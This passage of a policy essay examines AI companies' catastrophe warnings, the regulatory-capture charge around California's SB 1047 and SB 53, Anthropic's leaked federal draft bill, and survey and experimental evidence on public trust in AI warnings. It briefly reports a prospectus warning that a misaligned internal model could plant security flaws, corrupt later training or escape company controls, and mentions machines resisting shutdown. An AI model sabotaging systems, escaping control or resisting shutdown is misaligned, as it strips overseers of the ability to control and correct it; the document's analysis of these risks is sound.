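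Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, objects that Anthropic wrote so much about risks to shareholders and so little about risks to everyone else. He wants AI companies to publish a second prospectus for the public. Share filings exist to inform investors, which partly explains the imbalance. A filing might not need to cover an accident that harmed millions of people but never affected the company's accounts.

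### Models that nobody outside can buy

In September both companies were reportedly working on new, more powerful models, according to Nolan. A company can use a model in its own work before selling it, so keeping the model off the market removes only some of the danger. Nolan reported that Anthropic warned in its prospectus that a model with the wrong goals, used internally, could introduce security flaws into the company's systems or into the training of later models, or escape the company's controls. Models working on their own might also act faster than human reviewers could follow, according to Mills.

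News of a stronger unreleased model could help a company's business, because investors would expect a better product soon. It could also hurt if the model seemed too dangerous to release, because the company would have paid to train a model it couldn't sell. Outsiders can judge the danger for themselves only if the company lets them test the model. The evaluators Amodei promised to admit could do this if Anthropic let them test its unreleased models and publish their findings.

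## AI laws and the charge of regulatory capture, 2023–2026

Anthropic could choose to admit outside evaluators, but only a law could make every AI company do the same. Heads of AI companies have asked for laws since 2023, usually while warning of catastrophe, and critics have accused them of seeking regulatory capture. Companies' responses to specific bills test the authority claim, that warnings tilt regulation in favor of the companies that issue them.

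### How capture would work

In 1971 the economist George Stigler argued that industries often seek regulation because it can keep competitors out. Warnings about AI could have this effect if they persuade officials that AI is dangerous and officials then require tests, audits and reports. These cost a small company about as much as a large one, so the large company is barely affected while the small one may give up. If they cost $20 million a year, for example, that would be 0.1% of revenue for a company that takes in $20 billion, but half the revenue of a startup that takes in $40 million. Developers who give their models away have a further problem, because they cannot switch off copies that other people have downloaded.

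If a size threshold limits the duties to companies with revenue above $500 million, the startup pays nothing. A company just above the threshold still pays 4% of its revenue, 40 times the share the $20 billion company pays, so the largest companies keep some advantage over their nearest challengers.

A company can also gain from regulation that excludes no competitors. It can persuade lawmakers to require only what it already does, or to pass a weak national law that overrides stronger state laws, which American lawyers call preemption.

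Among AI companies that warned of catastrophe, some backed binding rules, some resisted them, and some sought weaker or national rules to replace stronger ones. Backing a rule fits Stigler's theory only if the rule hurts the company's rivals more than the company itself. A company that resists a rule gives up the barrier to entry he described, though it may still be steering regulation in its own favor by keeping it weak.

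### Altman's request for licenses

On May 16, 2023, two weeks before he signed the statement on extinction, Sam Altman told a US Senate subcommittee that if AI went wrong, it could "go quite wrong". He proposed a federal agency that would license the most capable AI systems and revoke the licenses of companies that broke its safety standards. He also wanted independent audits, and asked senators not to burden startups or open-source developers working on a smaller scale.

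Licensing could have protected OpenAI from newcomers at the top of the market. But Congress did not create the agency, and Altman became less keen on rules as they became more specific. Within days of calling for the agency, he threatened to pull OpenAI out of the European Union over its AI law. In May 2025 he told the Senate that requiring government approval before a release would be disastrous for America's lead in AI. If he had wanted licensing to shut out rivals, he gave up on it just when OpenAI could most easily have afforded a license. Overall, he has warned about AI while resisting binding rules.

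### California's two bills

California's legislature offered a better test because it passed two bills on catastrophic risk, both written by State Senator Scott Wiener. The sponsors of the first, SB 1047, included the political arm of the Center for AI Safety, which had organized the extinction statement. Both bills covered models trained with more than 100 trillion trillion arithmetic operations, a scale that few companies had reached.

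| | SB 1047 (2024) | SB 53 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome | The governor vetoed it | The governor signed it |
| Size threshold, besides computing power | Training cost above $100 million | Revenue above $500 million a year for the heaviest duties |
| Main duties | Take reasonable care to prevent catastrophe, be able to shut the model down, hire outside auditors | Publish a safety framework, describe new models, report serious incidents |
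| Harm it aimed to prevent | Mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage |
| Largest penalty for a first violation | 10% of the cost of the computing used in training | $1 million |

OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed SB 1047. OpenAI said that Congress should make such rules and that the bill could drive talent out of California. Meta said it would discourage companies from publishing their models. Marc Andreessen's investment firm, a16z, and the startup incubator Y Combinator campaigned against it on behalf of startups. Elon Musk supported it, although it would have applied to his company, xAI. After Wiener made many of the changes Anthropic asked for, the company wrote that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill, partly because it covered only the largest models,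 whereas someone worried about capture would have objected to rules that burdened smaller developers.

Daniel Kokotajlo and another former OpenAI employee wrote that Altman kept calling for regulation but opposed it once there was a bill, SB 1047. This opposition is hard to explain with capture theory, which predicts that startup investors will fight such a bill, and so will a company like Meta that gives its models away. But OpenAI and Google kept their best models closed and could easily afford the auditors the bill required. If warnings were a way to win costly rules that shut out rivals, both companies should have supported the bill.

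Amodei gave his own account in a post on X in December 2026, which 凤凰网科技's *一边训练Claude，一边给AI“踩刹车”* (2026), a Chinese news report, translates in full. He says Anthropic quickly concluded that every large AI company hated SB 1047 and that Newsom would almost certainly veto it unless at least one of them became neutral. Amodei spent hours a day for several weeks on the bill, drafting alternative versions and trying to soften the industry's opposition, and he thinks he nearly succeeded. He says one investor threatened him like a mafia boss to make Anthropic oppose the bill outright, while safety advocates attacked the company for wanting to weaken it.

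If Amodei was right about the politics, large companies had something close to a veto. That supports part of the authority claim, because outsiders had no such power. But it doesn't show that the companies got this power by warning about AI's risks. Meta's opposition also mattered, and its chief AI scientist ridiculed warnings of extinction.

Amodei read economic theory to see whether the charge of capture had any merit, and decided that capture is real in some industries but that critics' arguments about AI mostly made no sense. He was judging his own case, two years later, in reply to criticism. Part of his account of the negotiations can be compared with Anthropic's published letters, which makes it more useful than his verdict. The letters show that the company both backed a binding rule and made it milder. Among other changes, it suggested limiting the state's power to sue a developer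 before any harm had occurred.

The next year, Anthropic endorsed SB 53 before the legislature passed it. OpenAI asked Newsom to treat companies as complying with California's rules if they had accepted comparable European or federal ones. Trade groups that represent Google and other technology companies opposed the bill. Meta called the law a positive step after Newsom signed it.

SB 53 required little new from Anthropic, which already published a safety framework and long reports on its models. Its endorsement is therefore weaker evidence that the company gave something up than support for a strict bill would have been. Amodei says that Anthropic had drafted a stronger version, and that Wiener had to compromise to get a second large company to stay at least neutral. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, which compares state bills with international rules, reports that the strictest state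 proposals failed while modest ones that mirrored industry practice became law. The companies influenced these laws mainly by keeping them close to existing industry practice.

### Sacks's accusation

In October 2025 Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark published an essay about his fear of the technology he was helping to build. White House adviser David Sacks replied on X that Anthropic was "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". He blamed the company for a "state regulatory frenzy" that he said was hurting startups.

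Amodei answered a week later that startups were among Anthropic's most important customers, so harming them would make no sense. He also pointed out that Anthropic had supported an exemption in SB 53 for companies with revenue below $500 million. This is a good answer to the charge as Sacks made it, because a startup that builds an app on another company's model has no duties under SB 53, and the heaviest duties fall on Anthropic and its largest competitors. A company just above the threshold might have had reason to complain, but Sacks did not name such a company.

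Sacks was right that Anthropic was pushing for state laws. Amodei says that SB 53 later helped the company promote stronger bills in Florida, Tennessee, Utah, Louisiana and Massachusetts, and that it played a key part in passing the country's strongest law, in Illinois. He also believes that some government departments were hostile to Anthropic partly because of this campaign. A company that wants to control its regulators does not usually antagonize them, though Anthropic may have expected to gain more from the states than it lost in Washington.

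### Money against the rules

Political spending shows how donors expect a law to affect them. In August 2025, a16z and OpenAI president Greg Brockman were among the backers of Leading the Future, a new political group that started with more than $100 million in commitments. It supported candidates who preferred light national rules to varying state ones. Meta put tens of millions of dollars into separate groups.

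Capture theory can explain a16z's money more easily than Brockman's. The firm invests in startups that costly rules would hurt, whereas Brockman was a leader of one of the companies that, according to the theory, those rules would protect.

In February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, a group that supports candidates who favor regulating AI. That was a more serious commitment than a letter of endorsement, but it was less than a thousandth of the $30 billion Anthropic raised from investors the same month.

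### The fight over preemption

In 2025 Congress considered a ten-year freeze on state AI rules, with no federal rules to replace them. Amodei argued against the freeze in *The New York Times* that June and asked for a national transparency law instead, according to CryptoSlate's *Anthropic CEO calls for AI transparency*. The Senate rejected the freeze in July. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) expected the idea to return in a new form, because large technology companies still wanted to be free of state rules. The Center for American Progress (2025) warned that overriding state laws could entrench the industry's power and called for strong federal minimum standards that states could exceed.

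OpenAI and Anthropic both published plans for a federal AI law in June 2026. The Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) observes that OpenAI's plan described preemption of state laws in far more detail than how models would be tested, what level of danger would count, or who would do the assessing. The plan left policymakers most of the work of making its system function. Eight days later, Anthropic released its own plan and urged Congress not to block state laws without a "rigorous" federal law on catastrophic risk, according to Sunil's *Anthropic urges US to not block state AI regulations* (2026).

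Another proposal in Congress came from Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat. It began as a discussion draft in June and became the FRONTIER Act in July. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* reports that the draft would have overridden state laws on AI model development for three years. Brad Carson, a former congressman who leads an AI safety advocacy group, told CQ Roll Call (carried by ArcaMax) that the proposal turned the existing floor of state law into a federal ceiling.

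Obernolte had tried for months to find a Democrat who would support overriding state laws. According to Salib, Trahan wrote that the announcement of Claude Mythos's hacking abilities had motivated her. This is unusually direct evidence that a company's warning changed what a legislator was willing to support. The proposal was a mixed result for Anthropic because it would have imposed new duties on the company while removing some of the state laws it had campaigned for.

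### The voluntary accord

On September 29, 2026, less than three weeks after Amodei called for a slowdown, AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump. "Super Intelligence" is the administration's term for all AI. The law firm Arnold & Porter describes the commitments as voluntary in *What's In A Name?* (November 2026). Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (December 2026) that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year.

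A voluntary agreement cannot shut out small competitors, since it places no duty on them. It could still help the signers if Congress decided that their promise made a binding law unnecessary. Whether the accord has that effect depends on how the companies use it. Amodei has treated it as a step toward legislation, and wrote that it recommended measures similar to his promise to admit evaluators.

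Anthropic's reaction to the accord annoyed Nathan Calvin of Encode, an advocacy group that had helped sponsor both California bills. He objected to the company's comment that "you can't do safety from second place", which resembles its founders' original argument for building AI. According to *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Amodei accepted that Anthropic could have handled this better.

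### Anthropic's leaked draft

On October 16 *Politico* published a draft federal bill that Anthropic had been privately showing lawmakers. The bill would let the government block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of causing more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control, according to Reuters' *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety bill to lawmakers, Politico reports* (2026).

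Under the procedure, an outside evaluator would examine the company, which could pay the evaluator as long as the fee did not depend on the result. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026), an evaluator who found an imminent danger would have 72 hours after finishing the assessment to tell the Commerce Department. The department would then have to make its own detailed case to a federal court. The judge would owe no deference to the department or the evaluator, and would have to consider the harm a ban would do to the company, its users and the public.

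Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, collects the objections. Calvin, who said the draft made him "viscerally angry", pointed out that it did not tell the judge to consider the harm of leaving a dangerous model on the market. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research group, noted that evaluators would not need a license or have to meet any standard, so they would compete to offer the cheapest and least bothersome audits. The Commerce Department could never set standards for evaluators or decide what counted as a safe model. Hashim found the draft better than the FRONTIER Act in some respects, including its provisions on company security and on AI that automates AI research.

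The draft would also have overridden California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315. Amodei had written in June that Anthropic helped pass all three. The FRONTIER Act would have overridden them too, but Anthropic's draft would also have barred state legislatures and courts from suspending a model because of catastrophic risk.

This is the clearest example of a company warning about AI while seeking national rules to replace state ones. It is harder to say whether the national rules were weaker. SB 53 mainly requires companies to disclose information, while the draft would have added outside evaluations and a way to block a model. But under the draft, states could not have gone further, and federal officials could not have tightened the rules as AI improved. Mowshowitz thought the draft was not clearly better than passing no law.

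The draft doesn't fit Stigler's theory well, because lax audits and a high bar for government action would have protected Anthropic and its competitors equally from the government, rather than protecting Anthropic from competition. Anthropic had a particular reason to want this protection, since officials had forced it to shut off two models in June. But Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, concluded from that episode that the government needed a formal power to stop a model first and argue in court afterward, because some mistakes with advanced AI cannot be undone.

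Safety advocates now accused Anthropic of putting its business first by trying to override state laws, a year after Sacks had accused it of regulatory capture for promoting them. Both charges could be true only if the company's aims had changed or if it had wanted state laws mainly as a way to get a national law it liked.

According to Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, Anthropic soon promised to rewrite part of the draft. Anthony Cimino, its head of federal affairs, said the company would clarify that states could set standards for evaluators and regulate a company's ability to shut down a model. He defended using a court as a safeguard against abuse, and noted that the damage and casualty thresholds came from California law.

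### Amodei's second essay and his reply to critics

On November 30, with Democrats due to take control of Congress in January, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) set out five principles for a federal law. Companies would have to assess risks, submit to testing and audits, and give outside evaluators the access Amodei had proposed in September. They would also have to observe a speed limit that prevents AI from fully taking over its own improvement, and slow down or withhold models that are not safe enough.

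The essay's position on preemption differed from the leaked draft's. In passages that Mowshowitz quotes, Amodei wrote that a federal law should be "primarily a floor rather than a ceiling", and that obeying it should not protect a company from lawsuits. If Anthropic lobbies for this, it will be backing binding rules as well as warning about AI's risks. The change followed a public backlash and an election that made stricter laws more likely, so we cannot tell from the essay alone whether conviction or politics caused it.

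*Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) reports that the proposals were poorly received outside Anthropic. Anthropic's shares still soared that day, according to *Anthropic stock soars Monday as CEO pushes for federal regulations* (Nitzberg, 2026). Investors may have bought because they expected regulation to hold back Anthropic's rivals, but they may also have doubted that any law would pass or been reacting to unrelated news.

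In his December post, Amodei took responsibility for the leaked draft. He said that some congressional offices had asked Anthropic to put its June plan into legal language, that the text should not have looked like a complete bill, and that its preemption clause was too broad. He added that he had not read the draft, because the company was not seriously trying to get a bill passed.

This account has two problems. In October an Anthropic spokesperson had described the draft as "sensible policies we believe Congress should act on", which sounds like an attempt to pass them. Amodei also said he meant the draft to match his June essay, but the essay called for the government either to evaluate models itself or to authorize and inspect private evaluators who followed set standards. The draft had no such standards. Amodei admitted that he hadn't read the draft, which may explain the mismatch,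 but it also means that Anthropic showed lawmakers a plan to override three state laws without its chief executive checking the text.

The lawmakers' request is evidence for the authority claim, since they asked a company for the wording of a law that would govern it. Anthropic was not the only organization with this kind of access, because Encode and the Center for AI Safety's political arm had helped to sponsor SB 1047, though that bill failed.

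Amodei still defends requiring the government to go through a formal process, such as a court case, to block a model. He argues that an agency with unlimited power often becomes lax, while one that has to justify its decisions to a judge develops stricter methods. His argument may be true of routine approvals, though he gives no example. It is less convincing in an emergency, when those who want to stop a model may have only days to prepare their case. He says Anthropic will support state and federal bills, or propose changes to them, based on how well they match his five principles, so critics can check the company's actions against those principles.

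## What surveys and experiments show about belief in AI warnings

The investors, customers and lawmakers in the earlier cases were reacting to many things at once, so it was hard to tell what effect the warnings had. Researchers can isolate a warning's effect by showing it to a randomly chosen group of people and not to others. They have tested the distraction claim this way, but hardly at all the credibility claim.

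### Do warnings of extinction distract people?

The main test is by Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi, political scientists at the University of Zurich, in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025). They ran three online experiments in 2024 with 10,800 people. People in one group each read five headlines, with their opening lines, about AI as a threat to humanity's existence. A second group read about harm AI does now, and a third about its benefits. A control group read nothing. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real news stories in the style of *The New York Times* so that differences in writing would not affect the results.

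Participants then rated statements about existential risks, immediate risks and benefits. They judged whether AI was capable of causing each outcome, how likely the outcome was within ten years, and how much it would matter if it happened. They came from Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research, and nobody took part twice. The February study had 3,000 Americans, the May study 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the June study 4,800 Americans.

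Hoes and Gilardi registered 69 hypotheses before collecting the data. With that many tests, three or four would pass the usual 5% threshold by luck even if the headlines had no effect, so they also calculated stricter, adjusted P values. A P value is the chance of seeing a difference at least as large as the one observed if the headlines had no effect. The table shows how the existential headlines changed ratings compared with the control group, with the adjusted P value in parentheses.

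| Rating | February | May | June |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI can cause existential harm (1 to 5) | +0.28 (under 0.01) | Not asked | +0.25 (0.01) |
| AI can cause existential harm (1 to 10) | Not asked | Not asked | +0.31 (0.25) |
| AI can cause immediate harm (1 to 5) | +0.18 (under 0.01) | Not asked | +0.12 (0.22) |
| AI can cause immediate harm (1 to 10) | Not asked | Not asked | +0.14 (0.56) |
| Immediate harm is likely (1 to 10) | Not asked | +0.36 (0.37) | +0.07 (0.71) |
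| Immediate harm would matter (1 to 10) | Not asked | −0.42 (0.051) | +0.11 (0.67) |

The headlines made people somewhat more worried about catastrophe but did not consistently lower their concern about present harm, which rose in February. The only result that supports the distraction claim is the fall of 0.42 points in May, which just missed the threshold for statistical significance and did not recur in the larger June study. The June results are compatible with anything from a fall of about 0.2 points to a rise of about 0.4, so if extinction headlines do make present harm seem less important, the effect is probably small. Participants also thought AI was more capable of causing present harms than existential ones, and more likely to cause them.

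These are good experiments on a narrow question. A person can rate both kinds of harm nine out of ten, but newspapers have limited front-page space and legislatures have limited time for hearings. When Kayser-Bril and the editors of *Nature* said that talk of doom distracts people, they were largely concerned with those limits. An online survey that shows people five headlines cannot measure which stories editors assign, which research foundations fund or which bills legislators drop. The control group had also lived through a year of warnings about extinction, so the experiments measured only the added effect of reading five more headlines.

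### Do warnings make AI seem more capable?

According to the investment claim, people infer from a warning that AI is powerful and therefore valuable. The closest test of this is the ratings of AI's capability, which rose. But participants were rating whether AI could cause a catastrophe, just after reading five headlines suggesting that it could. An investor has to believe that AI can do profitable work, which is a different question. In May, Hoes and Gilardi also asked how powerful people thought AI was, but they don't discuss the answers in their article, which is about distraction. A direct test would show people a warning and then ask what they would pay for the product.

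A sympathetic audience may react much more strongly. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that the median estimate of the chance that AI causes extinction or something similarly bad rose from 50% before an event at Harvard University to 70% after it. The attendees had chosen to come, and their median before the event was already ten times what AI researchers gave in 2023. There was no comparison group, so some attendees may have raised their estimates because they could tell what the organizers expected.

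*From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025) tested messages about AI on 1,063 people and found that existential risk was the weakest theme for mobilizing them. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that warnings of doom are unusually effective at getting the public's attention, though they might still impress corporate customers.

### Does it matter who gives the warning?

A researcher could test the credibility claim by giving everyone the same warning but telling some people it came from an AI company, others a professor, and others an employee who had quit. Such experiments are scarce, but *Data for: Who Defines the Risks of Artificial Intelligence?* (Zhang, 2026) describes a similar one. In April 2026, 635 Chinese adults read about AI risks and were told that the information came from AI, scientists, governments, AI companies, traditional media or popular science commentators. Former employees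 were not among the sources. The experiment also varied how visible the risk was, which made 12 groups of about 53 people each, so only fairly large differences in belief would stand out from chance. Zhang released the data and described the design but did not state a result.

An older experiment on other subjects suggests how people may respond to AI warnings from sources they distrust. In 1951 the psychologists Carl Hovland and Walter Weiss gave students articles on four subjects, including whether anyone could yet build a nuclear-powered submarine. Some students thought the submarine article was by J. Robert Oppenheimer, who had directed the laboratory that built the atomic bomb, and others thought it came from the Soviet newspaper *Pravda*. Overall, the net share of students who moved toward an article's view was about 23% when they trusted the source and 7% when they did not. Four weeks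 later the difference had disappeared, apparently because students no longer connected the argument with its source. If AI warnings work the same way, people may dismiss a company's warning as marketing when they hear it but still be more worried a month later.

People also give speakers credit for arguing against their own interests. In 1966 Elaine Walster, Elliot Aronson and Darcy Abrahams found that a convicted criminal was persuasive when he argued for giving the courts more power, but had little effect when he argued for giving them less. Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic should be persuasive for the same reason. An executive's warning is harder to classify because it could attract investors or lead to regulation, and listeners' judgments probably depend on which outcome they expect.

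Professionals also discount sources that have something to gain. In 2012 Aaron Kesselheim and colleagues gave 269 American doctors summaries of invented drug trials. The doctors trusted a trial less, and were less willing to prescribe the drug, when the summary said a drug company had funded the trial. This is roughly the right response according to the earlier calculation about AI firms with something to sell. But the doctors discounted well-designed trials as well as weak ones, although a rigorous method gives a sponsor less room to distort the result. Someone who made the same mistake about AI would dismiss a company's report of a software flaw that anyone can inspect as readily as an executive's estimate of the chance of extinction.

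#### What false alarms do to trust

Failed forecasts could also damage trust, and the best evidence comes from studies of weather warnings. The economists Kevin Simmons and Daniel Sutter found in 2009 that tornadoes killed and injured more Americans in places with a higher rate of recent false alarms, presumably because fewer people took shelter. But JungKyu Rhys Lim and colleagues surveyed more than 4,000 people in the southeastern United States and found that a county's false alarm rate did not predict whether residents took shelter. Most residents did not know the rate and thought the warnings were more accurate than they were.

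In a 2015 experiment by Jared LeClerc and Susan Joslyn, participants got advice from a computer and decided whether to treat a town's roads against ice. Those who got many false alarms followed the advice somewhat less. Telling participants the probability of freezing helped them more than slightly reducing the false alarms did. This suggests that people who warn about AI would lose less trust when a predicted date passes without the event if they had given a probability with the date.

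The comparison with AI is limited because people in tornado country get many warnings and learn within an hour or so whether each was right. People who hear that AI could cause extinction within decades can't check the warning for years, so they are more likely to judge it by related events, such as the disappointing launch of GPT-5.

### What Americans told pollsters

Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published on September 30, found that 73% of Americans were very or somewhat concerned that future AI could threaten human survival. It also found that 74% had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies, while only 3% trusted them a lot.

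The two majorities must overlap. Even if everyone who was not concerned also distrusted the leaders, at least 47% of Americans would be both concerned and distrustful. Their distrust of the companies has not led them to dismiss the danger. Some people may worry because they distrust the companies, since a dangerous technology is more frightening in careless hands.

Other polls that month had similar results. In a Politico poll, most Americans believed AI leaders' warnings that their technology could destroy humanity (Landymore, *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI*, 2026). Nearly three in four people in a Reuters/Ipsos poll thought technology companies were doing too little to prevent harm (International Business Times, *Americans Are Growing More Worried About AI*, 2026). When CBS News asked Americans why AI companies encourage people to use AI, large majorities said the companies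 wanted to gain more power and replace human workers.

These results are evidence against the credibility claim as it applies to the general public. Its supporters could answer that even more people would worry if the warnings came from someone they trusted. Only an experiment that varied the source of the warnings could settle that question.

#### Did opinion change after the September warnings?

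Several polls in 2026 asked whether AI was developing too fast. Fox News polled voters in January (RealClearPolling, *Americans See More Risk Than Reward From Artificial Intelligence*, 2026), and YouGov (2026) ran a poll for *The Economist* in May. AP-NORC, a polling center run by the Associated Press and a research organization at the University of Chicago, interviewed 2,140 adults in late September, about two weeks after Coxon resigned (Labow, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*, 2026).

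| Poll | When in 2026 | Too fast | About right | Too slow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fox News | January | 59% | 33% | 6% |
| YouGov | May 9–11 | 71% | 27% | 2% |
| AP-NORC | September 24–28 | 64% | 27% | 8% |

The apparent drop in Americans' concern about AI in the table, just as its makers began to warn of extinction, more likely comes from differences in how the pollsters recruit people and word their questions than from a real change. Only polls that repeat the same question can show a change in opinion.

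Quinnipiac asked whether AI would do more harm than good in people's day-to-day lives. In March 2026, 55% expected more harm, up 11 points in a year, according to Bloomberg Government's *More Than Half of US Says AI Likely to Harm Them* (2026). The figure had barely changed in late September, at 53%. Gallup (2026), working with Bentley University, asked whether AI does more harm than good in general. The share who thought so fell from 40% in 2023 to 31% in 2025, then rose to 39% in 2026.

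Quinnipiac's figures show that opinion of AI was worsening well before September, so the warnings that month cannot have caused that change. Concern about jobs seems to have mattered a great deal. Pew Research Center (2026) found in June that young adults were increasingly wary of AI and worried that it would take jobs. Nearly eight in ten people in the Gallup survey expected AI to reduce the number of jobs over the next decade, Semafor reported, and only 27% trusted businesses to use AI responsibly. In a poll described by RealClearPolling, however, more people named higher electricity bills than job losses as their biggest concern.

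However, a question about daily life might miss a growing fear of extinction. YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026), based on a poll from September 18 to 21, reports that worry had increased. In the poll, 53% of Democrats called AI's risks very serious, compared with 29% of Republicans. Some Republicans may have been following President Trump, who had just rejected a slowdown, but Democrats were already slightly more likely than Republicans in May to think AI was moving too fast.

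Many people had also accepted the warnings long before Coxon resigned. In an October 2025 YouGov survey of 1,770 adults for Yahoo News, 53% thought it somewhat or very likely that AI would destroy humanity, according to SmarterArticles' *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (2026). In the same survey, 85% of people who had used chatbots found them at least somewhat helpful. Serazio might take this as a sign that fear and sales go together, but people could have formed the two opinions separately, one from the news and the other from using a chatbot.

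#### How wording changes the answers

The 53% who thought AI was likely to destroy humanity and the 73% who were concerned that it could threaten human survival were answering different questions. Someone who puts the chance at 2% could reasonably be concerned and still call it unlikely. Numerical answers can be even less reliable than verbal ones. In a 2023 survey by the Forecasting Research Institute, people's median estimate of the chance of human extinction by 2100 was 5% when they answered with a percentage, but about 1 in 15 million when they answered with odds. Most people probably have no settled figure in mind.

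Support for regulation is high however pollsters ask about it, but support for stopping AI development depends on what other options a poll offers. In a poll by the Future of Life Institute (2025), which campaigns for a halt, just under two-thirds of adults supported an immediate pause until AI was proven safe. When Quinnipiac offered people four options in September 2026, 30% wanted companies to stop developing powerful AI until its safety could be evaluated, and 47% wanted them to slow down. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) also found that Americans preferred slowing AI to stopping it. Many people who would accept a milder measure seem to choose a pause when it is the only one a poll offers.

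Quinnipiac found that 86% of respondents would require AI companies to meet independent safety standards even if this slowed development. In March, 74% thought the government was doing too little to regulate AI, up from 69% a year earlier, according to The Decoder's *Americans are using AI more than ever while trusting it less*. Support for rules was therefore already high when the industry's leaders asked for a slowdown. But the public doesn't want those leaders to write the rules. In the Future of Life Institute's poll, technology companies ranked fourth among the groups people wanted to decide how advanced AI develops, behind international scientific organizations, government regulators and independent scientists.

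### What AI researchers believe

Researchers know more about AI than the public does, and those outside AI companies have less reason to promote it. In 2024 Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 1,580 people who had presented papers at large AI conferences. Most were academics with no company affiliation, according to Alexander. Over half gave at least a 10% chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power, and 72% wanted safety research to get higher priority.

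Concern is therefore common among people who do not work for AI companies. Finding out whether employment makes any difference would require comparing company researchers with academics who do similar work. Alexander argues that outsiders are just as worried, but gives no figures for the companies' own staff. Academics can also benefit from AI seeming important, because it brings their field students and grants.

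A very similar survey from the year before shows how much the wording matters. AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) covered 2,778 researchers and put the question about extinction in three ways:

| What the researchers estimated | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that AI causes extinction or severe disempowerment | 5% | 16.2% |
| Chance that it does so within 100 years | 5% | 14.4% |
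| Chance that people's inability to control AI causes it | 10% | 19.4% |

Loss of control is only one way AI could cause extinction, so extinction from loss of control cannot be more likely than extinction from AI overall. Yet the median estimate was twice as high among researchers who were asked specifically about loss of control. Different people answered each version, so no individual necessarily contradicted themselves, but naming a particular cause seems to have made disaster easier to imagine. The means are also much higher than the medians because a minority gave very high estimates. A headline could accurately report a median of 5% or a mean of 16%.

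Only about 15% of the researchers invited in 2023 took part, and worried people may have been more willing to answer. Suppose that 300 of 1,000 researchers are worried, and that 24% of them respond, compared with 12% of the other 700. The survey would then have 72 worried respondents and 84 others, so 46% of respondents would be worried, compared with 30% of all the researchers. According to its *FAQ*, AI Impacts tried to prevent this by writing to every author it could reach, concealing the topic in the invitation, paying people to take part and sending many reminders. These steps make a large bias less likely but cannot rule it out.

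Researchers who know the arguments for concern tend to be more worried. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), a survey of 111 AI experts, found that those least familiar with the basic ideas of AI safety were the least concerned about catastrophe. Only 21% had heard of "instrumental convergence", the idea behind Bostrom's argument in *Superintelligence* about machines that resist being switched off. Reading the arguments may have made people more worried, or people who were already worried may have been more likely to read them.

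AI researchers still seem to take the warnings seriously. More than half of those in a new survey favored slowing or stopping development of the most advanced systems (Sandle, 2026, *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*). The question was different from the one in 2023 and 2024, so the result does not show that concern grew. But support for a slowdown would probably be much lower if marketing and missed forecasts had badly damaged the warnings' credibility among researchers.

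### Officials are a separate audience

None of these surveys can show what legislators and their advisers believe, and public opinion may have little influence on what they do. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* points out that people favor strong AI rules but rank AI low against other issues. When voters do not care much about a subject, politicians and lobbyists have more freedom to decide it among themselves. AP-NORC found no clear electoral reward for either party on AI: 23% trusted the Democrats more, 21% trusted the Republicans more and 39% trusted neither to do a good job.

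The best evidence for the credibility claim comes from officials' reactions. Sacks and Krishnan cited GPT-5's launch as evidence against the warnings, although Sacks had already rejected them. The announcement of Claude Mythos led Representative Trahan to take the warnings more seriously. These examples suggest that officials respond to events that seem to confirm or refute a warning, but they don't show how most officials think.

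An official can also believe a warning and still refuse to act on it. President Trump opposed a slowdown because he feared that China would gain an advantage, according to *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026). Someone with that fear might reject a slowdown even if a disinterested scientist proposed it, but might accept one if there were a way to verify that China was slowing down too.
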